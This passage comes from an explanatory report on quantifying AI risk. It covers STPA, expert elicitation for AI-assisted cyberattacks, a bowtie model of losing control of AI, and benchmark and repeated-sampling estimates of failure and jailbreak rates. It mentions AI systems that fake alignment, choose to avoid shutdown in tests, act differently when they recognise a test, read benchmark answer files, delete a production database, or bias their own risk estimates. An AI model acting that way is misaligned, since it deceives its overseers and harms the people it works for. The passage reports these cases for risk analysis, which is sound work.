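Google says it has found hundreds of scenarios this way, with each analysis taking some weeks of an engineer's time. It gives no figures for how many of the scenarios were realistic, or how many outages came from causes its analyses missed.

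Leveson and Thomas make the much broader claim that in every comparison with fault trees, event trees and two other established methods, STPA found all the causes the older method did and many more, often involving software, and took less time and money. In some comparisons, the system had already had an accident that the analysts did not know about, and only those using STPA found its cause. Testing analysts on an accident they have not heard of is a good design. But Leveson and Thomas do not name the systems, say how many analysts took part or report how many causes each method found. They refer readers to presentations at MIT's own workshops. Without those details, it is hard to tell how much of the advantage came from the method and how much from the analysts' skill. A longer list of causes also does not prove that an analysis is better. Carlucci and colleagues, for example, reduced 250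 scenarios to 35 types.

### The dispute over probabilities

The main objection to STPA is that it produces a list of scenarios but does not measure how much risk there is. An insurer cannot calculate a premium from the list, and a developer cannot use it to show that the risk is below a limit. STPA can help with the risk modelling that the European Code of Practice calls for, but not with the risk estimation.

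Defenders reply that the numbers would often be made up. According to Leveson and Thomas, an analyst can combine failure probabilities only if the failures are random, and the behaviour of software and people is not random in that way. Carlucci and colleagues declined to rank their hazards by likelihood, because estimates made from public documents alone would look better founded than they were. There are no past cases of catastrophic loss of control to count. Mylius argues that expert judgement without numbers may be the most appropriate method when data are this sparse and the possible harm is severe.

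Leveson and Thomas also mention a calculated failure rate that was badly wrong. The maker of an aircraft battery had calculated that a cell would vent once in 10 million flight hours, but in 2013 two of the batteries malfunctioned within two weeks. The case is a reason to be cautious about calculated probabilities, but it also shows that they can be tested. Because the maker had predicted a rate, two events were enough to show that something was wrong with the analysis. A list of scenarios can't be tested this way because it doesn't include predicted frequencies.

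Some practitioners who defend STPA have already moved towards a compromise. Snover, an engineer at Google, describes the MIT approach as absolutist because its users design things like nuclear plants and are expected to deal with every scenario. A commercial software company cannot afford to do that. Klein agrees that estimating a probability accurately takes a great many samples, so his team ranks scenarios by the number of ways each could happen and, more importantly, by the cost of preventing it. This works well for cheap fixes. It is less useful for expensive ones, because the count depends on how finely the analyst divides the ways a scenario could happen, and a low cost does not show that a fix is worth having.

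The claim that software does not fail at random is also weaker for AI agents than for the software Leveson and Thomas had in mind. Even a conventional program that always gives the same output for the same input has a failure rate in use, because its inputs vary. An agent can also act differently on two attempts at the same task. The imaginary firm can count how often its agent connects to the wrong database over a year's work, and that count is useful to the firm even though it may not hold at another.

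A firm can therefore use STPA to find the paths and then measure the ones that happen often enough. The original example, with 60 wrong destructive commands a year, gave 0.3 permanent losses. Suppose the firm had measured the reviewer's miss rate of one in ten only on requests that named the database. It now finds that 15 of the 60 wrong commands come with a summary that leaves the name out, and that the reviewer approves all 15. The reviewer still misses one in ten of the other 45, or 4.5 a year. With the backup failing 5% of the time, as before, expected losses are then:

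(15 + 4.5) × 0.05 = 0.975

That is more than three times the first estimate. The firm can decide to put the database's name in the summary without this figure, since doing so takes almost no effort. Its insurer needs the figure and could not have got it from the original fault tree, because that tree treated every request as being as easy to check as the ones the firm had measured.

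## Risk models whose numbers come from expert judgement

The imaginary firm can measure how often its reviewer misses a bad command, because the reviewer handles such commands every week. Nobody has comparable data on how often criminals will use a future AI model to black out a region, or on how likely people are to lose control of such a model. To put numbers on these risks, analysts ask specialists for estimates through a structured procedure called expert elicitation. The nuclear industry has long done this for accidents too rare to count.

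The most detailed models of this kind for AI concern misuse, specifically cyberattacks by people who use AI as a tool. Their figures don't apply to accidents by agents, such as a coding agent deleting its owner's database. A firm could use the same method to study accidents, but would face many of the same problems.

### From a scenario to a range of losses

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes a six-step method. In its underlying equation, risk is how often somebody sets off a sequence of events, multiplied by the probability that the sequence runs to its end, multiplied by the damage if it does.

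The first step is to choose scenarios. In cybersecurity, each scenario combines a type of attacker, a type of target and a type of attack. Murray and colleagues' lists allow 560 combinations, so they keep only those that are realistic, have mostly been common in the past, and are likely to be made easier by AI. They accept that this favours familiar attacks over new ones, such as an AI agent attacking self-driving cars with an AI-driven worm. They argue that new kinds of attack will make up only a small part of the risk over the next 12 months.

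The analyst then breaks each scenario into quantities that a specialist can estimate: the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes in a year, the probability of success at each stage, and the damage from a successful attack. Third, the analyst uses historical records and case studies to estimate these quantities for a world in which attackers get no real help from AI.

The fourth and fifth steps account for AI. The analyst picks a benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks) for each quantity, ranks its tasks by difficulty, and selects about five of them. For each task, experts answer a question of this form: if this is the hardest task an AI can solve reliably (more than nine times in ten), how likely are attackers with access to that AI to complete this stage? The answers link benchmark scores to probabilities, so an analyst can use a new AI model's score to look up the estimate.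 They do not establish how well benchmark scores reflect real capability.

The experts follow the IDEA protocol, which is meant to reduce overconfidence. They answer alone, discuss their answers, and then answer again, and the analyst combines the second set. For each quantity, they give the lowest and highest plausible values, a best guess, and their confidence that the true value lies between the two limits.

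In the last step the analyst turns each expert's answers into a curve showing how likely the expert thinks each value is. For probabilities, Murray and colleagues use a Beta distribution, a flexible curve that stays between 0 and 1 and can lean towards either end. For quantities with no natural ceiling, such as the number of attackers, they use a related curve called PERT. If its lowest value is a, its most likely value m and its highest value b, its mean is:

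(a + 4m + b) / 6

A Monte Carlo simulation then draws one value from each curve, multiplies the values together, records the result and repeats this many times. Each round uses only one expert's answers, so a pessimistic expert's estimates for different stages stay together.

The width of the result's range depends heavily on whether the errors are independent. Suppose a model multiplies three quantities, each with a plausible range whose top is ten times its bottom. If the errors are independent, a high draw for one will often offset a low draw for another, and the top of the product's range is about 54 times the bottom (assuming each quantity follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale). If all three errors go in the same direction, the top is 1,000 times the bottom.

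### Nine models of AI-assisted cyberattacks

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to nine scenarios, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. In the scenario it describes most fully, a gang of about ten people breaks into a company with 75 to 250 employees through a flaw in its public-facing software, copies its data, encrypts its systems and demands a ransom.

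Without AI, they estimate that ten such gangs each make 200 attempts a year, that 6.4% of attempts succeed, and that each success costs the victim about $0.8 million. The expected loss is:

10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8 million = about $102 million a year

The estimate of ten gangs is the product of several assumptions. Murray and colleagues start with 700 affiliates, the crews that carry out attacks using ransomware groups' software. They base this number partly on a single group that once had 193 affiliates. They assume that about 200 of the 700 are gangs of the right size, that 40% of those gangs attack companies of this size, that 40% of those both copy and encrypt data, and that 29% of those get in through a software flaw. Their range for the final number of gangs is 1 to 40.

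They also compare the model with real ransom payments. The model implies that these gangs collect about $20 million a year, or about $600 million when scaled up to all affiliates. That is not far from the $813 million that the analytics firm Chainalysis reported for 2024. This gives the model some support, but ransoms make up only a fifth of the estimated cost of an attack. The check also cannot reveal an error in the number of gangs, because that error cancels out when they scale up the total.

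To estimate the effect of AI on this scenario, Murray and colleagues invited 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. Each expert estimated ten quantities for each of five benchmark tasks, making 50 estimates, and gave a range and a written reason for each. They did this in two rounds. The experts disagreed much more about the number of attackers and the damage than about probabilities, and their disagreement about those two quantities grew as the tasks got harder. One expert gave a figure that was a third of the baseline without AI, and may have ignored the baseline.

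An expert whose answer is far from everyone else's has some reason to give a wide range. Murray and colleagues used a correlation to measure how closely each expert's ranges followed this pattern, with 1 meaning a perfect match. The correlations ran from 0.08 to 0.8, with a mean of 0.38, so at least some of the experts were probably over- or underconfident.

In seven of the nine scenarios, the best AI of October 2025 raised the expected loss above the baseline. An AI that could solve every benchmark task raised it further. The increase came mainly from additional attackers in some scenarios, and from attacks being more likely to succeed or more damaging in others.

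The ranges are very wide. For the ransomware scenario, the estimated annual loss with the AI of October 2025 has a 90% range from $8.8 million to $1.75 billion, a factor of about 200. With an AI that solves every task, the range is $30 million to $2.9 billion. AI has improved a lot since October 2025, so the second range may now be more relevant. Both ranges cover only uncertainty about the average yearly loss, not how much losses would vary from year to year. Murray and colleagues recommend modelling rare, extreme attacks separately. They also advise against basing decisions on the exact figures, and think the models are more useful for comparing risks and setting priorities.

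### Language models as simulated experts

Those ransomware ranges come from a language model, not from the nine people. Eliciting estimates from experts for one scenario took so long that Murray and colleagues used human experts only for ransomware and had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 produce estimates for all nine scenarios. They gave the model five roles, including a malware analyst and a specialist in network defence.

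On ransomware, where a comparison was possible, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. Because these differences multiply, the human experts' estimate of the total increase in risk was in some cases more than ten times the simulated experts' estimate. The simulated experts also agreed with one another more than the human experts did, perhaps because the five roles were too similar. They sometimes gave a lower risk for a harder task, which is inconsistent because the question states that the AI can also do all the easier ones.

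In two scenarios, ransomware attacks on large companies and espionage by states, AI appeared to reduce the risk. The simulated experts reasoned that the AI tools of the time would hinder skilled attackers. But part of the reduction came from the shape of their ranges. Suppose the baseline number of attackers has a lowest value of 2, a most likely value of 10 and a highest value of 42, which gives a mean of 14 by the PERT formula. If a simulated expert keeps the most likely value at 10 but narrows the range to between 5 and 15, the mean falls to 10 and the expected loss would drop by 29%.

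At a workshop held by Jackson and colleagues, some participants were concerned that simulated experts are a new idea with little evidence behind it. There was also a strong wish to find out whether they could substitute for human experts, since people who know both AI and the relevant field are scarce and expensive. Jackson and colleagues warn of circularity, because the estimates come from the kind of system whose risk is being estimated. A more capable model might recognise what its answers are for and bias them.

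### Broad bands instead of exact figures

Assessors can also respond to uncertainty by giving less precise answers. In the Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI framework (Wisakanto et al., 2025), they place each scenario in a band of likelihood and a band of severity. The bands span orders of magnitude, and a ten-level matrix combines them into a risk level. According to Murray and colleagues, assessors estimate likelihood by multiplying three probabilities: that the AI has a capability, that somebody misuses the capability if it exists, and that the misuse causes harm if it happens.

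The framework covers more than misuse. According to Jackson and colleagues, assessors go through a list of an AI system's capabilities, knowledge, means of acting and areas of impact, and consider how both competence and incompetence could lead to harm. They trace paths forwards from the system and backwards from the damage, and record their assumptions. This should help them find scenarios that a selection based on past attacks would miss, though Murray and colleagues think the number of scenarios could be overwhelming.

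Bands are reasonable when experts disagree by a factor of ten, but they cannot show small improvements. If a band covers a tenfold range, a firm that halved its reviewer's error rate would usually stay in the same band.

### A precise estimate of loss of control

A model of humans losing control of AI, published in June 2026, gives a much more precise estimate, a 12.8% chance by 2070 with a 90% range of 11.3% to 14.4%. The model is a bowtie diagram, with the unwanted event in the middle, a fault tree of its causes on the left and an event tree of its consequences on the right.

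The left side has six threats, each with a starting probability and two or three barriers that might stop it. One is deceptive alignment, in which an AI pretends to share its developers' aims. The model gives it a 20% starting probability and three barriers, which fail with probabilities of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.45:

0.2 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.45 = 0.027

Adding the results for all six threats gives 12.4%. The simulation's figure is slightly higher, mainly because some of the ranges are skewed upwards. The starting probabilities add up to 89%, so the barriers reduce the risk sevenfold. The table shows how the total changes when all the barriers move to one end of the model's ranges and the threats stay the same.

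| Failure probabilities of the barriers | Chance of losing control by 2070 |
|---|---|
| No barriers at all | 89% |
| Every barrier at the weak end of its range | 21% |
| Central values | 12.4% |
| Every barrier at the strong end of its range | 7% |

If the threats also move to the ends of their ranges, the result ranges from 4% to 30%. The published range is far narrower because the simulation draws every value independently, so high and low draws mostly cancel out. But "scalable alignment techniques" are a barrier against three of the six threats. If they work worse than expected against one, they will probably work worse against the others too. The model's own sensitivity analysis varied only one group of barriers at a time.

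Little evidence supports the failure values. According to the model's notes, many of them are the modellers' own inferences and appear in no source. The 0.6 for containing an AI rests partly on role-playing exercises in which one person, playing the AI, tried to talk another into letting it out. The modellers find it reassuring that their result agrees with expert surveys, but they took some of their inputs from the same surveys.

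They also report an expected severity of 1.85 on a ten-point scale if control is lost, and conclude that the consequences would usually be moderate. The score does not support that conclusion, because their formula already multiplies severity by the chance of losing control. Dividing by that chance, 12.8%, gives about 14, which is off the scale because the formula adds up six outcomes that could occur together.

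### What people leave out of a fault tree

Experts can only estimate the failure paths they are shown, and psychologists have tested how well people allow for the missing ones. In *Fault Trees* (1978), Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein showed people a tree of reasons why a car might fail to start. Its branches included the battery, the fuel system and the ignition, and the last branch was "all other problems". People estimated how many failures out of 100 belonged to each branch, and put about 8 under "all other problems".

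Other groups saw the same tree with three branches removed. Anyone who noticed the missing branches should have counted those failures under "all other problems". The first group's answers imply that this branch should have risen to 47 in one version and 61 in another, but people put it at 14 and 23. Experienced mechanics made the same kind of mistake.

This problem directly affects the cyber models. A Bayesian network can include a "leak" term, an allowance for causes that the analyst has not modelled. Murray and colleagues acknowledge its importance but set it to zero to keep their first version simple. The experiment suggests that asking experts to estimate the term would help only partly, since they would probably set it too low.

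Later research found that the list of branches affects the answer more generally. Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, argue that people start by dividing probability evenly among the options they see and then adjust too little. Splitting an option into several can therefore make it seem more likely. In *Support Theory* (1994), Tversky and Koehler asked people what share of deaths in the United States come from natural causes, and the average answer was 58%. When another group judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, the answers added up to 73%. The true figure was about 92%, so the separate judgements were more accurate in this case.

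MacGregor and Armstrong (1994), in *Judgmental Decomposition*, found that people estimated very large and uncertain quantities more accurately when they estimated the parts and multiplied them. For other quantities, the method often made estimates less accurate. These results give some support for breaking up a global total such as annual ransomware losses, but less for dividing one attack into many small probabilities, which the experiments did not test.

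Murray and colleagues recognise the trade-off, so they avoid splitting a step when there are data on its overall outcome but not on how that outcome comes about. An expert asked whether a state's hackers will get into a network can draw on a general sense of how often they succeed by any route. If the analyst asks only about particular routes, the estimates leave out what the expert knows about the others.

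### The multiple-stage fallacy

Multiplying a long chain of probabilities can also give an estimate that is far too low. The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. His best-known example is a 2015 article by the forecaster Nate Silver, *Donald Trump's Six Stages of Doom*. Silver gave Trump, who went on to win the Republican nomination, about a 2% chance of winning it. He reached that number by listing six stages that Trump would have to survive and giving him a 50% chance at each.

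Yudkowsky blames several habits. People forget that each probability should assume success at every earlier stage. A candidate who has survived four stages is evidently stronger than he first appeared, so his chance at the fifth should be higher. If the six probabilities were 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.9, their product would be about 14%, nearly nine times the product of six 0.5s. People also hesitate to give any stage a probability close to 1, and they overlook other routes to the same result.

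Small errors in expert estimates compound across stages. The ransomware model has nine stages at which an attack can fail. If experts set the chance of success at every stage 10% too low, the overall chance of success would be 61% too low.

One reply is that the multiplication itself is sound. If each probability is conditional on the earlier stages, the product is correct however many stages there are, and a single surprising election does not show otherwise. Murray and colleagues ask their experts to assume that the previous stage has succeeded, but people may not manage to do this.

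Judging the whole chain at once has the opposite bias. In *On the Subjective Probability of Compound Events* (1973), Bar-Hillel found that many people preferred a bet on drawing a red marble seven times in a row, with replacement, from a bag that was 90% red over a bet with a 50% chance of winning. The seven draws have only a 48% chance. An expert who doesn't break a risk into steps may therefore overestimate it.

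It makes sense to estimate a risk both ways and investigate any large difference. Joe Carlsmith's report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) multiplied six conditional probabilities and reached about 5% for a catastrophe by 2070. Carlsmith later raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. A factor of two is small compared with the ranges in the cyber models, but it could matter if a regulator set a limit between the two figures.

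### Checking the models against events

The usual way to test a risk model is to compare its predictions with what happened, as insurers do with floods. Jackson and colleagues point out that for catastrophic AI risks there are no outcomes to compare predictions with, and that waiting for a catastrophe would defeat the purpose of assessing the risk. Participants in their workshop did not agree on what standard of proof would be enough instead.

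Even for cybercrime, where attacks are common, the records are inconsistent. Participants reported that sources differ widely in their estimates of damage. In the ransomware study, two sources put the share of victims who pay at about 30%, while a survey found that 56% had paid and got their data back. A model that matched one of these figures would not match the other. As criminals adopt AI for ordinary work, it also becomes harder to establish a baseline of how many attacks they would have carried out without it.

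Analysts can also run weaker checks. They can vary the inputs to see whether the most important factors keep the same ranking, which tests whether the model is stable but not whether it is right. Murray and colleagues tested a reviewer by secretly changing three of the twelve probabilities they had sent him, along with the reasons for them, and he objected to all three. This is good evidence that he read the model carefully, but he was only one expert and may have shared the authors' mistakes about the other nine.

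Jackson and colleagues suggest testing one part of a model at a time. In an uplift study, researchers give some people access to an AI and compare their performance on a task with that of people without access. If a model predicts that AI will double a novice's chance of completing one stage of an attack, such a study could show that the prediction is wrong without the need to wait for a real attack. Murray and colleagues hope to register such predictions in advance.

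One of their ransomware models predicts that once AI can solve all of BountyBench, a benchmark of real software flaws, each gang will attempt substantially more attacks, enough for security companies to notice. If attacks don't increase, that will count against the risk model, but the cause of any increase will be harder to establish because AI models improve continually and attack rates also change for other reasons.

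## Failure rates from benchmarks and controlled tests

A firm can estimate how often its agent issues a wrong command without asking experts, by giving the agent a set of tasks and counting the failures. The benchmark rate is the share of tasks on which the agent fails or does harm. This rate also depends on the choice of tasks, the software the agent runs in, and the grader (a person, a program or another AI model) that decides what counts as a failure.

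### What a benchmark rate depends on

The software used to run a benchmark can change the measured failure rate, as researchers at Princeton found when they audited their own tests. Their *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, a public scoreboard, covers 15 agents on two benchmarks, including GAIA, whose questions require web browsing and work with files. The audit showed that agents could open a file containing the correct answers, and that many had gone straight to websites with copies of them, which made failure look rarer than it was. The agents failed every task that used an Excel spreadsheet because a software component was missing, which made failure look more common, though neither problem had anything to do with the model. Some folder names also revealed which benchmark was being run, and a model that recognises a test may behave differently than it would at work.

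Answer keys can be wrong too. The scoreboard's other benchmark, τ-bench, simulates airline customer service. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), the paper behind the scoreboard, used only 26 of the benchmark's 50 airline tasks because another team had found errors in the other 24. The agents' measured accuracy rose significantly without those 24 tasks.

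Even the format of a question can affect the result. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) cites an experiment in which reformatting questions without changing their meaning shifted an older model's accuracy by up to 76 percentage points.

### Finding faults and measuring how often they matter

Zhao distinguishes testing to find faults from testing to estimate how often a system will fail in use. A tester looking for faults picks hard or suspicious cases, but estimating a failure rate requires cases that resemble ordinary work and appear in roughly the same proportions.

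A count of faults is a poor guide to risk because some faults hardly ever cause a failure. Zhao describes a study of nine large IBM products in which about a third of the known faults would each cause a failure, on average, once in 5,000 years of use. Fixing a hundred of those faults would prevent 0.02 failures a year, while fixing one fault that shows up every five years would prevent 0.2.

Suppose the imaginary firm writes 200 tasks in which the test database and the live one have nearly the same name, and its agent chooses the wrong one in 30 of them. That is a failure rate of 15%, while the firm's estimate for ordinary work is 0.05%. Both figures could be right. If similar names caused all the agent's mistakes, the figures would match if such names appeared in one ordinary task in 300. The 15% is a good reason to rename one of the databases, but it isn't an estimate of how often the agent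 will fail in deployment, because the test doesn't measure how often similar names appear in ordinary work.

τ-bench is closer to ordinary work. Its simulated customers ask for refunds and changes to their bookings, and an AI grader checks whether the agent broke rules such as verifying the customer's identity. Princeton's scores for following the rules range from 0.67 to 0.99, where 1 means that an agent broke none of them on any task. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation. An airline still could not use these scores as its own violation rate, because its customers will not make the same requests in the same proportions.

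At the other extreme, researchers invent scenarios to see whether a model will misbehave at all. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) had a model write 100,000 sets of standing instructions for AI assistants in fields such as sales and medicine. They then gave assistants with these instructions multiple-choice questions in which one option might, for example, help the assistant avoid being shut down. From a small sample of the instructions, they predicted the highest probability of a bad choice in a much larger sample, with an average error of 5 percentage points. They caution that a model's answers to such questions might not match its behaviour on more open-ended tasks. The figures also don't measure how often a working agent would face such a choice.

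### How many tests a rare failure needs

Suppose the firm runs 30,000 ordinary tasks on a copy of its system and loses no data. If the tasks are independent and each has a probability p of causing a loss, the chance of no losses in n tasks is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time. For large n it is about:

3 / n

Here that is 3 / 30,000, or one loss in 10,000 tasks. The firm does 120,000 tasks a year, so a test of this size with no losses is still compatible with 12 permanent losses a year.

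The firm's original fault tree gave a much lower estimate, 2.5 losses per million tasks. Supporting that figure by testing alone would take 3 / 0.0000025, or 1.2 million, tasks without a loss, which is ten years of the firm's use. The agent's true rate would also have to be below 2.5 per million for it to have a good chance of passing. At exactly that rate, it would cause three losses on average in 1.2 million tasks and have only a 5% chance of causing none. After a single loss, the firm would need about 1.9 million tasks in total to support the same bound.

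The first step in the path is much easier to test. If the agent wrongly issues a destructive command on 0.0005 of its tasks, 6,000 tasks will produce about three such commands. Three in 6,000 gives a 95% range from about 0.0001 to 0.0015, which is wide but narrow enough to rule out an estimate ten times too low. If all the mistakes happen during database maintenance, 600 maintenance tasks would provide about the same information.

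The firm can also test its reviewer by mixing harmless fake commands with the real requests, and test its backup by running destructive commands on a copy of the system with the agent's real credentials. Several thousand tests can then replace 1.2 million. This reduction depends on the failure-path model including any cause of failure that the steps share.

Engineers met the same limit long before AI agents. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, conclude that statistical testing cannot establish the reliability of life-critical software because it would take far too many tests. They reach the same conclusion for fault-tolerant software, which runs several separately written versions of a program and relies on their failing independently. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, likewise finds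 that engineers can scientifically justify only fairly modest claims of reliability. Rabanser and colleagues cite a US aviation target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. Supporting that target at 95% confidence by testing alone would require a thousand aircraft to fly non-stop for more than 340 years without a catastrophic error.

The 3/n rule also assumes independent tests, but repeated runs of one task are not independent. Rabanser and colleagues ran each of their 26 τ-bench tasks five times, for a total of 130 runs. If an agent broke no rules in any of them, the upper bound would appear to be 2.3%. But if all five runs of a task always gave the same result, there would be only 26 independent results, and the bound would be about 11%.

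Failures tend to cluster on particular inputs. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) took school maths problems and generated about 100,000 variants of each by changing the names and numbers. In a problem about juggling, 82% of one model's failures came when a certain fraction was 2/7. A test set that left out 2/7 would have missed most of them.

Kim and colleagues used this clustering to run fewer tests. Their method learns which inputs tend to fail, tests those more often, and gives those results less weight to compensate. In the best case, it needed 156 times fewer runs than random sampling for the same precision. They also used it to show that, of two models with over 99.9% accuracy on the same problem, one failed 2.4 times as often as the other. They could calculate the weights because they had defined the full set of variants and made them all equally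 likely. To use this method, a firm would first need to know how often each kind of task occurs in its own work.

### Reliability across 15 models

A single failure rate leaves out a lot that a user might want to know. Rabanser and colleagues measured four other properties: whether an agent gets the same result each time (consistency), whether it copes with small changes (robustness), whether it can tell when it has failed (predictability), and how often and how badly it breaks rules (safety). The table gives Princeton's lowest and highest scores for the 15 agents on some of these measures.

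| Measure | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Same outcome when the agent repeats a task | 0.55 | 0.87 |
| Accuracy kept when its tools sometimes fail | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| Accuracy kept when someone rewords the instructions | 0.76 | 0.96 |
| Ability to tell its successes from its failures (0.5 is chance) | 0.54 | 0.75 |
| Tasks with no broken rules | 0.67 | 0.99 |

The consistency score is the average of (2s − 1)² over all tasks, where s is the share of runs in which the agent succeeds at a task. An agent that succeeds in four runs out of five gets 0.36 for that task, and one that always fails gets 1, the maximum. Consistent failure can be an advantage because a firm can avoid giving the agent those tasks. Several readers spotted an error in an earlier version of the formula, which gave zero to every task with mixed results.

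The agents coped better with failing tools than with reworded instructions. The most accurate agent was 80% accurate, but it was close to chance at telling its successes from its failures. If the imaginary firm used an agent like this and saved its reviewer's time by sending on only the commands the agent was unsure about, it would let through a large share of the mistakes.

Rabanser and colleagues conclude that 24 months of new models brought large gains in accuracy but only small gains in reliability. Part of this difference may come from the scales, because even a weak agent can start with a high score, which leaves less room for improvement. The agents' accuracy ranges from 17% to 80%, while their overall reliability ranges only from 0.69 to 0.87. The least accurate agent has one of the higher consistency scores, 0.80, largely because it fails the same tasks every time. Rabanser and colleagues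 also removed most of the deliberate randomness from the models' answers where they could, which may have made the agents look more consistent than they would be in use.

The safety measure is the most relevant one for estimating risk, but also the crudest. It multiplies how often an agent breaks a rule by how serious the violations are, using weights of 0.25, 0.5 and 1, so a wiped database counts as only four times as bad as a minor violation. Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall score because an average could hide rare disasters, but such a narrow range of weights can also hide them.

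Rabanser and colleagues also argue that tests like theirs could have given early warning of several known failures, including when Replit's coding agent deleted a production database. That is plausible, but they matched the measures to the failures afterwards and did not test the agents involved.

### Asking the same question many times

Most safety benchmarks ask a model each question only once or a few times. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) gave four models 90 risky prompts, on subjects such as fraud and weapons, up to 100 times each. Another AI model graded the answers. The table shows how the failure rates of two small models changed with the definition of failure.

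| What counts as a failure | Gemma 3N E4B | GPT-OSS-20B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | 5.4% | 1.3% | 4.2 |
| Harmful answers and failures to refuse | 19.5% | 1.7% | 11.4 |
| Those, and incoherent answers | 19.5% | 7.8% | 2.5 |

Gemma often failed to refuse explicitly. The definition of a failure to refuse is strict and includes a response that discusses the subject academically without saying no, even if it gives no direct help. GPT-OSS sometimes produced gibberish, which a developer worried about misuse might ignore but a firm that uses the model for customer service could not.

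With only three answers per prompt, the two models had scored 0.978 and 0.989 out of 1. On Broadwater's scale, where a failure to refuse earns half a point, the grades from the 100-answer runs imply scores of about 0.88 and 0.92. Taking more samples makes an average more precise without pushing it up or down, so something else probably changed between the two tests, perhaps the grading. Broadwater attributes the difference to the greater number of samples. Repetition does reveal prompts that fail only occasionally, and the share of prompts with no failures fell for all four models.

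Broadwater converts the rates into expected failures per 100,000 queries, which gives about 19,500 for Gemma on the broadest definition of failure. That figure would be right only if every query were as risky as the test prompts. If one query in a thousand were that risky and the rest were harmless, the figure would be about 20.

A failure rate also depends on whether it counts answers or requests. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, gave five models 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of them when asked once. When Angell and colleagues sampled 10,000 answers to each request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74%. The 74% is a share of requests, so most of the answers to those requests could still be safe.

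### Estimating behaviour too rare to observe

A developer may test a few thousand prompts before releasing a model that will receive billions. Jones and colleagues tried to extrapolate from the smaller number to the larger. For each test prompt, they estimated the probability that the model would produce a specific bad output, even if it had not yet done so. They then looked at how the highest probabilities rose with the number of prompts.

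In this method, the logarithm of the highest probability of a bad output shrinks in size by a constant factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. Suppose the riskiest prompt in 100 has a 0.1% chance of a bad output, and the riskiest in 1,000 has a 1% chance. The natural logarithms are −6.9 and −4.6, a ratio of two-thirds. Multiplying by two-thirds twice more gives −3.1 and −2.0, or about 5% for the riskiest prompt in 10,000 and 13% for the riskiest in 100,000.

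In tests on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, 86% of the forecasts that extrapolated from 900 prompts to 90,000 were within a factor of ten of the true risk. Over a wider set of forecasts for the riskiest prompt, the average error was a factor of about 50. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they give a developer false confidence.

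These results rest on the strong assumption that prompts in deployment will resemble those in the sample. The "deployment" in each test was a larger batch of prompts from the same source as the sample, at most a thousand times its size. Jones and colleagues did not test what happens when users start asking for different things or attackers change their approach. They also fitted each forecast to just the ten riskiest prompts in the sample, so an unlucky sample can make the forecast inaccurate.

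In most of their experiments, Jones and colleagues measured the probability of one fixed sentence or keyword, which takes little compute but misses other ways of saying the same thing. Angell and colleagues estimate the probability of any harmful answer. They alter a model's internal activity so that it gives harmful answers more often, collect its answers, and correct for the change. If an answer is 1,000 times as likely from the altered model as from the original, it counts as a thousandth of an answer. The method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than asking the original model repeatedly. It requires access to the model's internals, and Angell and colleagues tried it only on single questions, not on agents working through a task. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, leave the model unaltered and concentrate their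 sampling on partly written answers that seem to be heading towards the rare outcome.

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimates how likely a prompt is to cause an extremely long answer, which is expensive to produce. The method requires only a model's replies, so the researchers could test commercial models such as GPT-5.4. It calculates the probability in stages. For example, if one prompt in ten leads to a long answer, one in ten of those to a very long one, and one in ten of those to an extreme one, the probability of an extreme answer is one in 1,000. The prompts come from an artificial source, and changing that source changed the estimates substantially. Eshra and colleagues say the results are for comparing models under controlled conditions, not for estimating how often the behaviour occurs in deployment.

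### Repeated attempts by an attacker

An attacker who fails can usually try again. If each attempt has a probability p of success, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)^k

When p is 1%, the chance of at least one success in a hundred attempts is 63%. The formula holds only if the attempts are independent and p is the same for each, and an average rate from a benchmark does not guarantee either condition. The table shows three sets of harmful requests on which a single attempt succeeds 1% of the time on average.

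| How the 1% arises | Chance of success within 100 attempts at a random request |
|---|---|
| Every request has a 1% chance per attempt | 63% |
| One request in ten has a 10% chance per attempt, the others none | 10% |
| One request in a hundred always works, the others never | 1% |

*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) allows for such differences by giving each request its own unknown chance of success. The chances follow a Beta distribution, which Murray and colleagues also use for their experts' probabilities. Letting the chances vary avoids the overestimate that comes from applying the average rate to every request.

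An attacker who learns from failure can do much better than the formula predicts. Suppose the chance of success starts at 1% and each failed attempt raises the chance on the next by one percentage point. The chance of at least one success in 20 attempts is then about 90%, compared with 18% if the chance on each attempt stayed at 1%.

Rewording a request can help an attacker even more. Angell and colleagues had an AI model paraphrase each harmful request in 25 ways, without trying to defeat the safeguards. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Llama-3.1-8B's estimated chance of giving a harmful answer was about one in eight million with the original wording and 28% with the most effective paraphrase. An attacker using the original wording would need about 2.5 million attempts to have the same chance of success as one attempt with that paraphrase.

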